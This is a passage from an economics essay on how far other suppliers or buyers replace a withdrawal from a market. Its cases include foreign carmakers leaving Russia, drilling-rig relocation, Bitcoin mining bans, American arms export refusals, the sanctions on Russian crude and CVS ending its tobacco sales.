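Foreign carmakers also left Russia in 2022, and their factories have recovered much less than Sakhalin-1. Plants in Russia built 450,000 passenger cars that year, 67 percent fewer than in 2021, according to Reuters' *Russian car production slumped to lowest since Soviet times in 2022* (2023). Production almost stopped in the summer because the plants relied on parts that foreign manufacturers no longer sent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Car sales in Russia collapsed by 58.8% in 2022 to 687,370 units* (2023).

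The plants themselves were easy to take over. Renault sold its Russian assets, which it had valued at about €2.2 billion, for one rouble, with an option to buy them back within six years (S&P Global (2025)). The sale transferred the buildings, assembly lines and workers, but not Renault's supply of parts. Without gearboxes and electronics, a car plant can't build the cars it was designed for.

Chinese companies filled much of the gap, mostly with cars built in China. *Russia is grappling with an influx of Chinese-made cars* (Wiśniewska 2025) puts their share of new passenger car sales at 9 percent in 2021 and nearly 60 percent in 2024, a rise from roughly 150,000 cars a year to about 900,000. Russian factories partly recovered, using Chinese transmissions, braking systems and electronics, and some began building Chinese models under Russian brands. They made about 60 percent more cars in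 2024 than in 2022, but still only a little over half as many as in 2021.

The table sets these figures beside those for Sakhalin-1.

| | Before the exit | 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhalin-1 oil, barrels a day | 182,000 (2021 average) | 84,000 (expected average) | about 200,000 (May 2023) |
| Cars built in Russia | about 1.36 million (2021) | 450,000 | about 720,000 (2024) |
| New cars sold in Russia | about 1.67 million (2021) | 687,000 | about 1.54 million (2024) |

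The sales figures for 2021 and 2022, from TASS's *Sales of new passenger cars and LCVs in Russia down 59%* (2023), include vans, but the 2024 figure doesn't, so sales recovered slightly more than these figures suggest. Other suppliers replaced almost all the lost sales within two years, but less than half of the lost production in Russia. If the carmakers' exit was meant to deny Russians new cars, it worked for about a year, but if it was meant to weaken Russian industry, its effect was larger and lasted longer.

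Neither measure isolates the effect of the carmakers' decision to leave. Sanctions and the war were also reducing production and demand, and some companies would have had trouble getting parts into Russia even if they had wanted to stay. Part of the fall in 2022 would therefore have happened without any voluntary exit.

More recent figures are also hard to interpret. Car sales in Russia fell by 15.6 percent in 2025, to 1.3 million, amid high interest rates and a higher recycling fee (The Moscow Times, *Lada Sales Plunge 25% in 2025*, 2026). Car output in the first eleven months was 12.6 percent lower than a year before (TASS, *Passenger car output in Russia down 12.6% in first 11 months*, 2025). Chinese brands' share of sales fell from 58.5 to 51.7 percent, which analysts linked to local production. Sales of imported foreign brands fell by 31 percent, while sales of foreign brands built in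 Russia rose by 70 percent and those of new Russian brands more than doubled (NAPI, *Which segments have grown in the declining car market*, 2026). Some of those Russian brands sell rebadged Chinese models, so the official share understates how far Chinese companies have replaced Western ones.

The replacement is weaker in some respects. According to Wiśniewska, the rebadged models cost about twice as much in Russia as in China. In July 2025 the Russian standards agency banned the sale of certain truck models from four Chinese makers, saying they failed braking and noise tests. Wiśniewska reads the ban mainly as protection for Russian manufacturers, so it is poor evidence about quality. Her point that Russia now imports cars it used to make is stronger evidence that the replacement is weaker.

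### Why the gaps differed

In Sudan, production continued because the oil, the equipment and most of the experienced owners stayed, and the seller handed over its stake in an orderly sale. Sakhalin-1 kept its oil and wells but lost its operator before anyone had the authority to take over. The Russian car plants lost their steady supply of foreign-made parts that fit the cars, which a new owner couldn't get by signing a contract with the old one.

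How much the length of the gap matters depends on the good. A driver who buys a car in 2024 instead of 2022 has gone without it for two years, and the carmakers who left can count that as an effect. Oil extracted in 2030 instead of 2022 causes nearly the same warming. Delaying production therefore achieves little if the exit is meant to limit emissions, but it may achieve a good deal if the exit is meant to cut a government's income during a war. A year into the war, Sakhalin's governor still expected the 50-billion-rouble loss to the regional budget, even though most of the missing oil could be sold later.

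### Drilling rigs that sail away

Closing an oil field keeps its oil in the ground, but the equipment that would have drilled there can raise output elsewhere. Oil companies usually hire deepwater rigs by the day. Drilling a well takes roughly six months, and the rig then moves to the next customer, carried across the ocean by ship if the journey is long.

After the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US government stopped issuing new drilling permits. Vreugdenhil (2021), in *Incomplete Regulation and Spatial Equilibrium in the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, used daily records of the world's deepwater rigs to track the effect. The share of US Gulf rigs that were drilling fell from around 95 percent to 20 percent. Owners sent rigs to the Mexican part of the Gulf, West Africa, Brazil and Canada, and brought rigs back when permits returned to normal.

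The moratorium shows that rigs move. To estimate how much extra oil they would produce after a lasting ban, Vreugdenhil built a model of the global rig market in *Supply-Side Climate Policies and Capital Reallocation*. It divides the world into eight regions and sorts rigs into three types by how deep they can drill. Each month, oil companies with a possible well decide whether to drill it and which type of rig to hire. Owners of idle rigs decide whether to wait, tow them to another region or scrap them. When a rig arrives in a new region, companies there can hire one more easily, so they drill some wells they would otherwise have dropped.

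Vreugdenhil then simulated a ban on the most complex wells, about the top third, which also tend to produce the most oil. With a ban in the United States alone, rigs that moved to simpler American wells added back 0.11 tons of carbon dioxide for every ton the ban saved. Rigs that left for other regions added another 0.26 tons. Together, these moves reduced the policy's benefit by 36.6 percent. The loss fell to 17 percent if Europe, Australia and South America joined the ban, and to 10.8 percent if the ban was worldwide, because rigs could still switch to simpler wells.

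This loss comes on top of replacement through the oil price. By a rough calculation, if a ban would have kept 100 barrels in the ground had no rigs moved, the rigs' movement offsets about 37 of them. If other producers replace 56 percent of the remaining 63, world oil use falls by about 28 barrels.

No owner scrapped a rig in any of Vreugdenhil's simulations, because a working rig was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and he put its scrap value at $5 million. The loss was still far from complete, because a rig that can drill a deep, high-pressure well in the Gulf of Mexico may be a poor match for the simpler wells available elsewhere. Some rigs that move also take work from rigs already there. When Vreugdenhil assumed instead that all rigs and wells were alike, the loss for the American ban doubled to 73.6 percent.

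The estimates depend on a model fitted to 2008–2015, when the deepwater market was fairly stable. Vreugdenhil could see which wells rigs drilled in the United States, but had to infer the wells in other regions from hire prices and how busy the rigs were. He also leaves out the construction of new rigs, arguing that a ban makes rigs less valuable. The American figure moved when he changed the cost of towing, but it stayed at around a quarter even in the case most favourable to a US-only ban.

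### Bitcoin mining, where the machines are interchangeable

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winner receives new coins and fees. A miner's chance of winning is its share of the network's total computing power. The software sets the number of new coins per block and adjusts the difficulty to keep blocks arriving at about the same pace, so more total computing power doesn't produce more coins.

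If a country bans bitcoin mining and its miners switch off, the remaining miners divide the same rewards among fewer machines. Mining becomes more profitable, so they add computers until the extra profit disappears. If the price of bitcoin hasn't changed, the network's computing power returns to its original level. L for computing power is then 1. The replacement can come from the banned miners' own machines, which fit in shipping containers and need little more than cheap electricity.

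China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the main real example. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ban largely moved mining to nearby Kazakhstan, which became the second-largest source of mining and suffered power cuts as demand for electricity rose. Some Chinese miners carried on, and Ibañez and colleagues' updated map of the industry still gave China 15 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining power after the ban.

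They then calculated what would happen if other countries banned mining, assuming that the lost computing power would reappear across the rest of the world in proportion to where miners already were. When L is 1, a ban raises emissions if the replacement electricity is dirtier than what the banned miners used. A ban in Canada, where much of the power comes from dams and nuclear plants, would add about 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 5.6 percent of the network's emissions. A ban in coal-dependent Kazakhstan would cut 3.4 million tonnes, or 7.6 percent. A nationwide ban in the United States would add a net total of only 287,000 tonnes, because emissions would fall in Kentucky but rise in New York and Texas.

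These figures assume full replacement without testing it, and they depend on where the miners go. Ibañez and colleagues cite an earlier study of a Chinese ban that found a 0.2 percent fall in emissions if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, and a 4.4 percent rise if they went wherever mining was most profitable. If Canadian miners moved to places with similarly clean power, the increase would be smaller.

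Even if miners move their machines abroad, a ban reduces emissions during the move. Ibañez and colleagues assume that the move takes two months and saves the equivalent of one month of the country's mining emissions. A ban would lastingly reduce the network's electricity use if it lowered the price of bitcoin, because mining rewards would then pay for less computing power everywhere.

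## Why arms buyers do not simply change supplier

A government that loses its supplier of fighter jets has much the same problem as Russia's car plants, because few other companies can make parts that fit. To replace the jets themselves, it must find another country that makes comparable ones and is willing to sell them.

### What ties a buyer to a seller

*Arms Transfers and Dependence* (Christian Catrina, 1988) sets out what makes a state depend on imported weapons. The Stimson Center's 2023 brief on American arms sales adapts Catrina's list to five factors: how serious a military threat the buyer thinks it faces, how much it can make itself, how many suppliers it already uses, whether other suppliers are open to it, and whether it can get parts, training and maintenance without the original seller. By these measures, a buyer's dependence can be very different for rifles than for advanced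 fighters.

| Factor | Rifles | Advanced fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An army can change rifles quickly, even in a crisis | An air force would have to retrain while it was in danger |
| Own production | Many countries can make their own | By 2022 only three countries had built the newest generation |
| Spread of suppliers | Using several makes costs little | Each type needs its own training, tools and stores |
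| Other sellers | Factories all over the world make comparable models | A few governments, each of which may refuse |
| Parts and upkeep | Simple | The maker supplies parts and know-how for decades |

Even when another country makes a comparable weapon, the buyer may be unable to get it. The other seller may be a rival of the buyer's allies, or may not want to deal with a government that most others shun. Some countries pay for American weapons with American grants, so they lose the grants along with the weapons, and a new supplier may be less generous. A buyer that starts to switch suppliers also risks its existing equipment, because the old seller can stop sending parts.

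The Stimson Center argues that the harshness of a refusal also affects whether buyers switch. A narrow suspension rarely makes it worthwhile to change supplier, while a full embargo may leave the buyer no choice. As an invented example, suppose a refusal costs an air force the equivalent of $300 million a year in lost capability, and converting to another country's aircraft costs $3 billion. Ignoring interest, the air force gains from switching only if it expects the refusal to last more than ten years. If the seller also stops supplying spare parts and the cost rises to $1.5 billion a year, the threshold falls to two years.

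For a single buyer, L can therefore be near 0 under a mild refusal and near 1 under a harsh one, with little in between.

### Pakistan and Turkey

The United States has repeatedly cut military aid to Pakistan over its nuclear weapons programme and after military coups, and has restored the aid when it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the only other maker of comparably advanced weapons, but Pakistan bought almost nothing from it because moving between the two camps was difficult both politically and in practice. Pakistan instead bought much more from China when Washington suspended supplies. But China was then selling it mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment, so these purchases replaced some of the quantity of the American supplies and much less of their capability.

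Pakistan also kept its American F-16 fighters, which it first obtained in the 1980s. They were better than what China offered, and Pakistanis saw them as a symbol of national status. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan made notable though narrow concessions to Washington to keep the aircraft supplied and maintained.

China has since become a much better substitute. It builds the JF-17 fighter jointly with Pakistan. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) reports that China supplied 80 percent of Pakistan's imports of major arms in 2021–25, up from 73 percent in the previous five years. The figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which measures the volume of weapons delivered, including gifts, in a common unit. The United States is no longer among Pakistan's three largest suppliers. Over decades, others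 replaced most of what it had supplied. The American suspensions explain only part of that, since the United States was also moving closer to India, Pakistan's main rival, while Chinese trade and investment in Pakistan were growing.

In Turkey, much of the replacement came from Turkish factories. After Turkey occupied part of Cyprus, Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted from 1975 to 1978. The shortages led Turkey to invest in its own defence industry, and the investment continued after American sales resumed. In the decades since, the share of defence equipment that Turkey buys abroad has dropped from 70 to 30 percent. The embargo can't account for all of that drop, because each later dispute with the United States gave Turkey another reason to build its own weapons.

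When American deliveries declined, Turkey bought mainly from other NATO members, whose equipment is compatible with what its forces already use. Germany, Spain and Italy were its largest suppliers in 2021–25, according to George and colleagues. Those alternatives depend on the allies' politics, and several European Union countries also suspended arms sales to Turkey after it attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria in 2019.

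Turkey did buy one major Russian weapon, the S-400 air defence system, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey did not then buy Russian fighters, as it would have if buyers moved easily between suppliers. Many observers took its threat to buy Su-35s as a bargaining tactic. Turkey kept pressing Washington for more F-16s, and as of 2023 it had not switched the S-400s on, for fear of further sanctions and of losing Western aircraft. It flies more F-16s than any country except the United States and has built its maintenance industry around them.

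The Stimson Center based its account on published material and a few interviews, and did no statistical test. Both buyers it studied had used American equipment for decades, and dependence should be strongest in such cases. The cases show that replacement can be slow and incomplete, but two are too few to show how often that happens.

### Armed drones, where buyers did switch

Armed drones are the best example of buyers finding another seller quickly. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles and similar technology. Its Category I covers craft that can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres, including large armed drones. According to the Middle East Institute, the United States had let only five close allies buy American armed drones of this kind: Britain, France, Italy, the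 Netherlands and Spain. In 2015 it turned down Jordan's request for the Predator XP, even though that model is unarmed.

The regime did not stop China from selling military drones. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought them, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. The Emirates seems to have turned to China as a substitute for the United States. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said its Chinese purchases began after the United States refused to sell it armed drones (RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019)).

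Catrina's factors help to explain why this was easy. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to DroneXL (2020), so almost every other buyer had no fleet, crews or stock of parts to abandon. A government could also add Chinese drones without giving up its American equipment. The Macau Daily Times reported that a satellite had photographed American surveillance drones and Chinese armed ones at the same airfield in southern Saudi Arabia.

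The quality of the replacements is less certain. Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, said in *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019) that the Chinese models were less capable than the American ones but that almost any state could buy them. VOA, the American broadcaster, described the Wing Loong II, which China sold to the Emirates, as roughly equivalent to the American MQ-9 Reaper.

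It is also hard to say how many Chinese sales the American refusals caused. DroneXL reports on research that found that 11 of 18 countries tracked between 2011 and 2019 bought armed drones from China. Some, such as Pakistan, might have done so whatever the United States did. China may also have sold to governments that the United States would never have approved. If so, more countries have armed drones than if the United States had supplied its friends and China had stayed out of the market. But China had its own reasons to build an export industry, and nothing suggests that it would have stayed out.

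The refusals didn't last. Watling said Washington lowered its threshold for selling drones partly because the Emirates had bought Chinese ones. The Trump administration later loosened the rules further by deciding to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters. An unnamed official told Reuters the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Washington now wanted to sell more partly to compete with Turkey, which Congress had pushed into making its own weapons in the 1970s.

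### Carter's attempt at restraint

In 1975 the United States accounted for about half of the world's arms transfers. Jimmy Carter campaigned on reducing them, and in May 1977 he announced as president that he would start with American sales and then seek agreement with other suppliers. His directive set an annual ceiling on the value of sales. It also barred the United States from being the first to bring an advanced weapon into a region, and barred companies from developing advanced weapons only for export. The rules exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jimmy Carter Administration* (1977).

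At first sight, the results seem to count strongly against unilateral restraint. *Promising Restraint* (Langvandslien 2004), a history thesis at the University of Oslo, reports official figures showing that American arms exports fell from $9.9 billion in 1977 to $7.7 billion in 1979, in 1982 dollars. Between 1977 and 1980, Soviet sales rose from $9.7 billion to $13.5 billion, British sales from $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion, and French sales from $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. Together these three countries gained $6.3 billion, almost three times what the United States had given up by 1979.

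Most of that can't have been replacement. The two superpowers rarely sold to the same countries, and Moscow's main customers, such as Libya, Syria and Cuba, bought almost exclusively from it. Their orders would have gone to the Soviet Union whatever Carter did. The arms trade had also been growing for years before Carter took office.

The American cut was also smaller than it looked. Officials kept sales under the ceiling by pushing some into the following year. The ceiling excluded sales that companies negotiated themselves, as well as services such as training and base construction, which came to $2.8 billion in 1978. The backlog of undelivered weapons grew from $27 billion when Carter took office to $43.5 billion when he left. In one case the administration itself arranged for European shipyards to replace American ones. The Shah of Iran bought $2 billion of warships from West Germany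 and the Netherlands in 1978, and the United States supplied the ships' weapons for $350 million, so only the smaller sum counted towards the ceiling.

Latin America is a better test because Carter restrained sales there throughout his term. The United States signed agreements worth $174 million with the region in the 1975 fiscal year, but only about $33 million in each of 1979 and 1980. Langvandslien writes that European suppliers filled the gap in many instances, but supports this with worldwide figures. French, British and West German sales together rose by nearly $5 billion between 1977 and 1981. That is dozens of times the American cut in Latin America, so the figures would look much the same whether the Europeans had replaced all of that cut or none of it.

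Carter refused to sell Taiwan the F-4 fighter in 1978 because he didn't want to damage relations with Beijing. His administration later tried to interest Taiwan in the Israeli Kfir, which was about as sophisticated and had the same American-designed engine. Taiwan declined. Langvandslien thinks it probably feared that drawing closer to Israel would offend Saudi Arabia, which supplied most of its oil. Taiwan's leaders also preferred American weapons because each purchase demonstrated American support. After Ronald Reagan barred new fighter sales in 1982, Taiwan began producing its own fighter, and in 1992 the United States agreed to sell it 150 F-16s. No foreign company had replaced the F-4s, although Taiwan's own fighter eventually did in part.

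Carter's officials expected other suppliers to undermine the policy unless they joined it. The secretary of state told Soviet diplomats that acting alone couldn't succeed in the long run, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The two governments held four rounds of talks between December 1977 and December 1978. The Americans wanted to begin with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where neither side had much at stake. The Soviet delegation also wanted to discuss East and West Asia, which the Americans took to mean China, South Korea and Iran. Carter told his negotiators to walk out if the subject came up, and the fourth round ended without agreement. In June 1979 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said Moscow was ready to resume, according to another State Department memorandum, but there was no fifth round.

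In 1978 Washington also asked its European allies not to make the arms sales it turned down. They ignored the request because their arms makers needed exports to stay in business, and Washington did not offer to buy a larger share of its military equipment from them in return.

When the Carter administration dropped its ceiling on arms sales in March 1980, its official reason was that other countries had not agreed to limit theirs. Langvandslien accepts this as a partial explanation but gives more weight to two other causes. Deferred sales had already used up much of the next year's allowance, and Carter wanted to arm more countries after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The policy was already failing for these reasons, but competition from other suppliers was easier to present publicly as the reason for ending it.

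### Where Russia's customers went

Russia's exports of major arms fell by 64 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and its share of the world total dropped from 21 to 6.8 percent. The world total rose by 9.2 percent over the same period (George and colleagues). If the 2016–20 total is 100, Russia's exports fell by about 13 and everyone else's rose by about 23, so other suppliers appear to have more than replaced the Russian loss.

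But most of the growth was in Europe, where imports more than trebled as Ukraine fought an invasion and its neighbours rearmed. On the same scale, European imports rose by about 24, while imports in the rest of the world, where Russia had sold most of its weapons, fell by about a sixth. American exports to Europe also more than trebled, but those to Asia and Oceania stayed level and those to the Middle East fell by 6 percent.

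Total arms imports by three of Russia's former big customers fell between the two periods, by 78 percent in Algeria, 72 percent in China and 51 percent in Egypt. China was replacing imports with weapons made at home, which SIPRI's trade figures leave out. Algeria had bought unusually heavily in 2016–20, and SIPRI may have underestimated its imports because the country is secretive about them.

India's arms imports fell by 4 percent, and Russia's share of them fell from 51 to 40 percent. If India's earlier imports are set at 100, Russian deliveries fell from 51 to about 38, while deliveries from other countries rose from 49 to about 58. Other foreign suppliers, the largest of which were France and Israel, therefore replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost Russian deliveries. Indian factories may have replaced some of the rest. These figures don't show how India would respond to a sudden loss,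 because it had been moving away from Russia for years. Russia's share was 70 percent in 2011–15, and after a decade of effort Russia was still India's largest supplier.

The fall in Russian arms exports was not a voluntary withdrawal, and it began before the invasion of Ukraine. George, Djokic and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2024*, report that Russian exports in 2020 and 2021 were well below those of any year in the previous two decades, largely because China and India had ordered less. They attribute the decline since 2022 mostly to Russia's decision to arm its own forces first, to trade sanctions, and to American pressure on buyers. Defense News (2024) reported that the number of countries receiving major Russian arms fell from 31 in 2019 to 12 in 2023. Some of the countries that stopped receiving them had lost their supplier and others had chosen to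 stop buying, but the trade totals don't separate the two groups.

Recent export figures weaken the usual prediction by American officials that Russia and China would step in if the United States stopped selling arms. The two countries supplied 12 percent of the world's arms exports in 2021–25, down from 27 percent in 2016–20. Russia is using its weapons itself, and China's exports grew by only 11 percent while Russia's collapsed. Pakistan received 61 percent of China's exports, and many of the largest importers refuse to buy major weapons from China for political reasons. Saudi Arabia, which Trump said would turn to Moscow or Beijing, got 77 percent of its imports from the United States in 2021–25, and its next two suppliers were Spain and France. It would have had to replace that 77 percent if the United States had stopped selling, but because the sales continued, the figures can't show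 what the Saudis would have done.

### A market with few sellers

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Ethics & International Affairs* that an uncompetitive arms market slows the spread of major weapons. When only a few governments make a weapon, each refusal removes a large part of the buyer's options. A seller with plenty of other orders can also afford to refuse, but one that needs every order to keep its factories open will find a reason to sell, as European governments did in the 1970s. New sellers were then entering the arms market, which Langvandslien describes as a buyers' market for all but some special weapons.

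By that reasoning, refusals should be more effective today. The five largest suppliers account for 70 percent of arms exports, and the United States alone accounts for 42 percent, more than the next seven countries combined. A government can also block a competitor's sale if the weapon depends on a component made in its country. Carter stopped Sweden from selling the Viggen fighter to India because the aircraft contained American parts, and for a time he stopped Israel from exporting the Kfir on similar grounds.

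Ukraine's experience in 2025 also suggests that arms buyers do not simply change supplier. When the United States cut its military aid, European states, Australia and Canada sent large quantities of their own, but total deliveries were still well below those of 2023 and 2024. At least 25 countries also agreed to buy weapons from the United States for Ukraine, including air defence missiles and guided bombs. They replaced some of the American money, but those weapons still came from American makers. The amounts are uncertain because the American government became more secretive about its deliveries that year.

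A dominant seller's refusals can be effective, but it may not refuse often. American arms exports rose by 27 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 and went to 99 states. If the dominant seller is also the most eager one, less competition may do little to slow the spread of weapons. Repeated refusals may also weaken a seller's dominance, because buyers that expect to be cut off have a reason to build their own arms industries. Turkey's exports have more than doubled since 2016–20, and its largest customers are Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which had also run into American restrictions. Refusals had little to do with the rise of some new sellers. South Korea supplied 47 percent of Poland's arms imports in 2021–25, slightly more than the United States, although Poland had no trouble buying American weapons.

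### Whether sales can buy influence if buyers can leave

American officials often defend arms sales by saying that they give Washington influence over the buyer. They also say that the buyer will go elsewhere if Washington attaches conditions. The Stimson Center points out that these two claims are in tension. A threat to withhold weapons works only if other suppliers can't fully replace them, at least for a while.

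The two claims, like the statements by Pompeo and Trump about Saudi Arabia, may be consistent if they refer to different periods. Washington would then have real influence in the short run but lose some of it each time it cuts off supplies, because the buyer starts to prepare for the next cutoff. Turkey's history since 1975 fits this fairly well.

Both claims can also be true, but of different weapons. The United Arab Emirates could easily buy Chinese drones, but would find it far harder to replace its American-made aircraft. Officials who talk about "arms" in general can use evidence that buyers easily switch suppliers of drones or rifles to defend selling fighter jets.

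A third possibility is that buyers value the seller's protection more than the weapon. A French or Chinese aircraft might have defended Taiwan's airspace, but only an American one signalled American support. This supports the claim that arms sales give the seller influence, but weakens the claim that buyers will switch suppliers, because a buyer that leaves also gives up the protection.

Dependence doesn't reliably produce obedience either. Turkey relied on American fighters and still bought Russia's S-400 air defence system, deepened its relations with Moscow, and fought Kurdish groups that Washington supported. Dependence did give Washington some narrow influence. Turkey left the S-400 switched off, and Pakistan made concessions to keep its F-16s flying. So a suspension can reduce the weapons a buyer has without changing its policies, which is enough if the aim is to limit the harm those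 weapons do.

Officials also tend to assume that a rival who takes over the sales will gain steady influence, although their own has been unsteady. China would take on the same difficult customer and many of the same disputes. The Stimson Center warns that when Washington overestimates the rival's gain, it keeps weakening its conditions to hold on to buyers, even when it gains little from the relationship.

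## Refusing to buy and refusing to stock

An air force that loses its supplier has to find another seller. In a boycott, the seller has to find other buyers, and the effect depends on how much of the refused quantity they take. When a shop stops stocking a product, the makers carry on and the shop's customers can buy it elsewhere.

### One barrel refused

If a city scraps its diesel buses and stops buying oil for them, producers are pumping more than buyers want at the old price, so the price falls. Some producers then cut back, and some drivers elsewhere use more of the cheaper fuel. Here, L is the share of the refused oil that other buyers take.

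Prest and colleagues worked out the effect of closing an oil field from the condition that supply must equal demand, and the same steps work for a refusal to buy. If b is the refused quantity, then

S(p) = D(p) − b, and therefore dp/db = −1 ÷ (S′ − D′).

Each refused barrel lowers the price by exactly as much as a withdrawn barrel raises it. Multiplying by S′ gives the change in output, and in terms of elasticities

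fall in total output per refused barrel = η ÷ (η − ε).

The same expression gave the replacement rate for a withdrawn barrel. With the average elasticities of oil supply (0.42) and demand (−0.33), it equals 0.56. Other buyers take the remaining 0.44.

| | A seller withdraws one barrel | A buyer refuses one barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | rises | falls |
| Other producers | pump 0.56 more | not applicable |
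| All producers | pump 0.44 less | pump 0.56 less |
| Other buyers | use 0.44 less | use 0.44 more |
| Fall in the total | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The fall in total consumption when a seller withholds a barrel and the fall when a buyer gives one up always add up to one barrel, whatever the elasticities. If both happen at once, supply and demand shrink by the same amount and the price doesn't change. Nobody else changes their plans, so the total falls by the whole barrel.

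So the more completely other producers replace withdrawn oil, the more a refusal to buy achieves. Someone who defends drilling on the ground that others would replace 95 percent of the oil must also accept that each barrel a motorist gives up cuts world output by 0.95 of a barrel, at least over the same period. The rule also helps a campaigner who doubts the published elasticities. If producers respond to price more than economists think, each barrel withdrawn by closing wells cuts output by less than 0.44 of a barrel and each barrel of demand given up cuts it by more than 0.56, so doing some of each reduces the risk of relying on a wrong estimate.

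Closing a field removes more oil when the price is high, but refusing to buy removes more when the price is low, because producers then respond more strongly to lost demand.

All this assumes that the buyer goes without oil. A driver who avoids one company's petrol stations and fills up at another's hasn't reduced demand. The boycotted company can sell to the customers the second company can no longer supply, and total sales stay the same. Most organised boycotts are of this kind because they target a particular seller. Trade sanctions are too, and they have left better records of where the goods went.

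### Where sanctioned goods went

The European Union's ban on seaborne Russian crude and the G7's cap on its price took effect on 5 December 2022. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, used the episode to estimate how much of the trade displaced by sanctions finds no new partner. Over the following year, Russia's seaborne exports to the sanctioning countries fell by about 91 percent, or about 2 million barrels a day, while its exports to Asia and Oceania rose by about 1.8 million barrels a day. Russian output stayed within roughly 200,000 barrels a day of its level before the invasion of Ukraine.

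They estimate the unrecovered share at 5 to 10 percent. The rounded export figures give 10 percent, the top of that range. In the terms used for a withdrawal, L was 0.9 or a little higher.

| Type of good | Share of displaced trade not recovered | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 5–10% | Calculated from Russian exports |
| Natural gas | 20–40% | A judgement, from Europe's difficulty in replacing Russian gas |
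| Machinery and specialised inputs | 50–80% | A judgement, from shortages of neon and palladium and from export controls |

Crude is easy to redirect because a tanker can sail to a different port and many refineries can use the cargo. Europe could replace piped gas only as fast as its liquefied gas terminals and pipelines allowed. Specialised inputs are harder still to replace, because a factory that needs a particular grade of neon or a particular machine part may have only a few possible suppliers and may have to test the replacement before using it. Russia's car plants had the same problem when foreign parts stopped arriving.

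The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence than the first. Bhattathiripad and Veetil say that their sources for gas and specialised inputs don't separate the trade that moved from the demand that disappeared, so they chose plausible ranges. Those rows also mostly describe buyers who lost a supplier, so they can't show whether a seller of gas or machinery would find new customers if its old ones stopped buying. These numbers matter because, in the paper's model of world trade, raising the unrecovered share from 10 to 60 percent increases the American loss from a complete break with China about sixfold, from 0.18 to 1.12 percent of economic activity.

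Russian sellers also had time to prepare. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which tracks ports by satellite, found that Russian trade had already shifted when the embargo began, and trade records show crude moving to Indian and Chinese buyers through the spring and summer of 2022. The satellite series has only ten months of data between the first sanctions and the embargo, too few to rule out a second, smaller shift in December. Still, a study that measured changes from the autumn of 2022 would miss much of the replacement.

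Some recovered trade is recorded under another country's name. Roughly 90 percent of Iran's exports of crude and condensate, a light oil, reach China through ship-to-ship transfers and relabelling as Malaysian oil, according to figures that Bhattathiripad and Veetil cite. Customs data alone would therefore suggest that Iran had lost its customers. China's recorded oil imports from Malaysia rose from about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2019 to about 1.1 million in 2023, which is more than Malaysia produces.

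An embargo that moves oil from Europe to Asia can still cost the seller money, because voyages are longer and new buyers demand discounts. L measured in barrels misses that loss, so it is the wrong test of an embargo meant to reduce the seller's income. For an embargo meant to keep oil in the ground, the Russian case is close to perfect substitution.

### Cigarettes at CVS

On 3 September 2014 CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. Cigarette makers could supply as many packs as before, and customers could buy them at petrol stations, supermarkets and other pharmacies. Pharmacies of every kind had sold only about 4.5 percent of American cigarettes in 2009 (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022, *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers*). One would naturally expect other shops to replace almost all of CVS's cigarette sales.

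Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) tested the argument in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, using a panel of households that scan everything they buy. They sorted 8,952 cigarette-buying households by where they had shopped in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco, then followed them for a year. They counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months.

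| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs in three months | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

The raw gap partly reflects how little the CVS-only households smoked. After adjusting for that and for income, age and other differences, Polinski and colleagues found them 38 percent more likely to stop than households that had never used CVS, with a margin of error from 6 to 81 percent. The proportion of CVS-only households that stopped also rose from 17 percent the previous year to 27 percent, while among all other households it stayed at 12 percent. The numbers are small, though, at 20 households in the first year and 25 in the second.

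Households that bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop buying them, and these households were CVS's main tobacco customers. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, the panel bought about 3.4 percent of its cigarettes at CVS, and households that also used another shop bought three-quarters of those packs. They may have smoked a little less, but the test covers only whether households stopped buying cigarettes altogether.

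Polinski and colleagues estimated the effect on total sales by comparing 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the retail market with three states where it had no shops. They concluded that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a fall of about 1 percent. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher not involved in the study, called the results "very strong evidence" in HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*.

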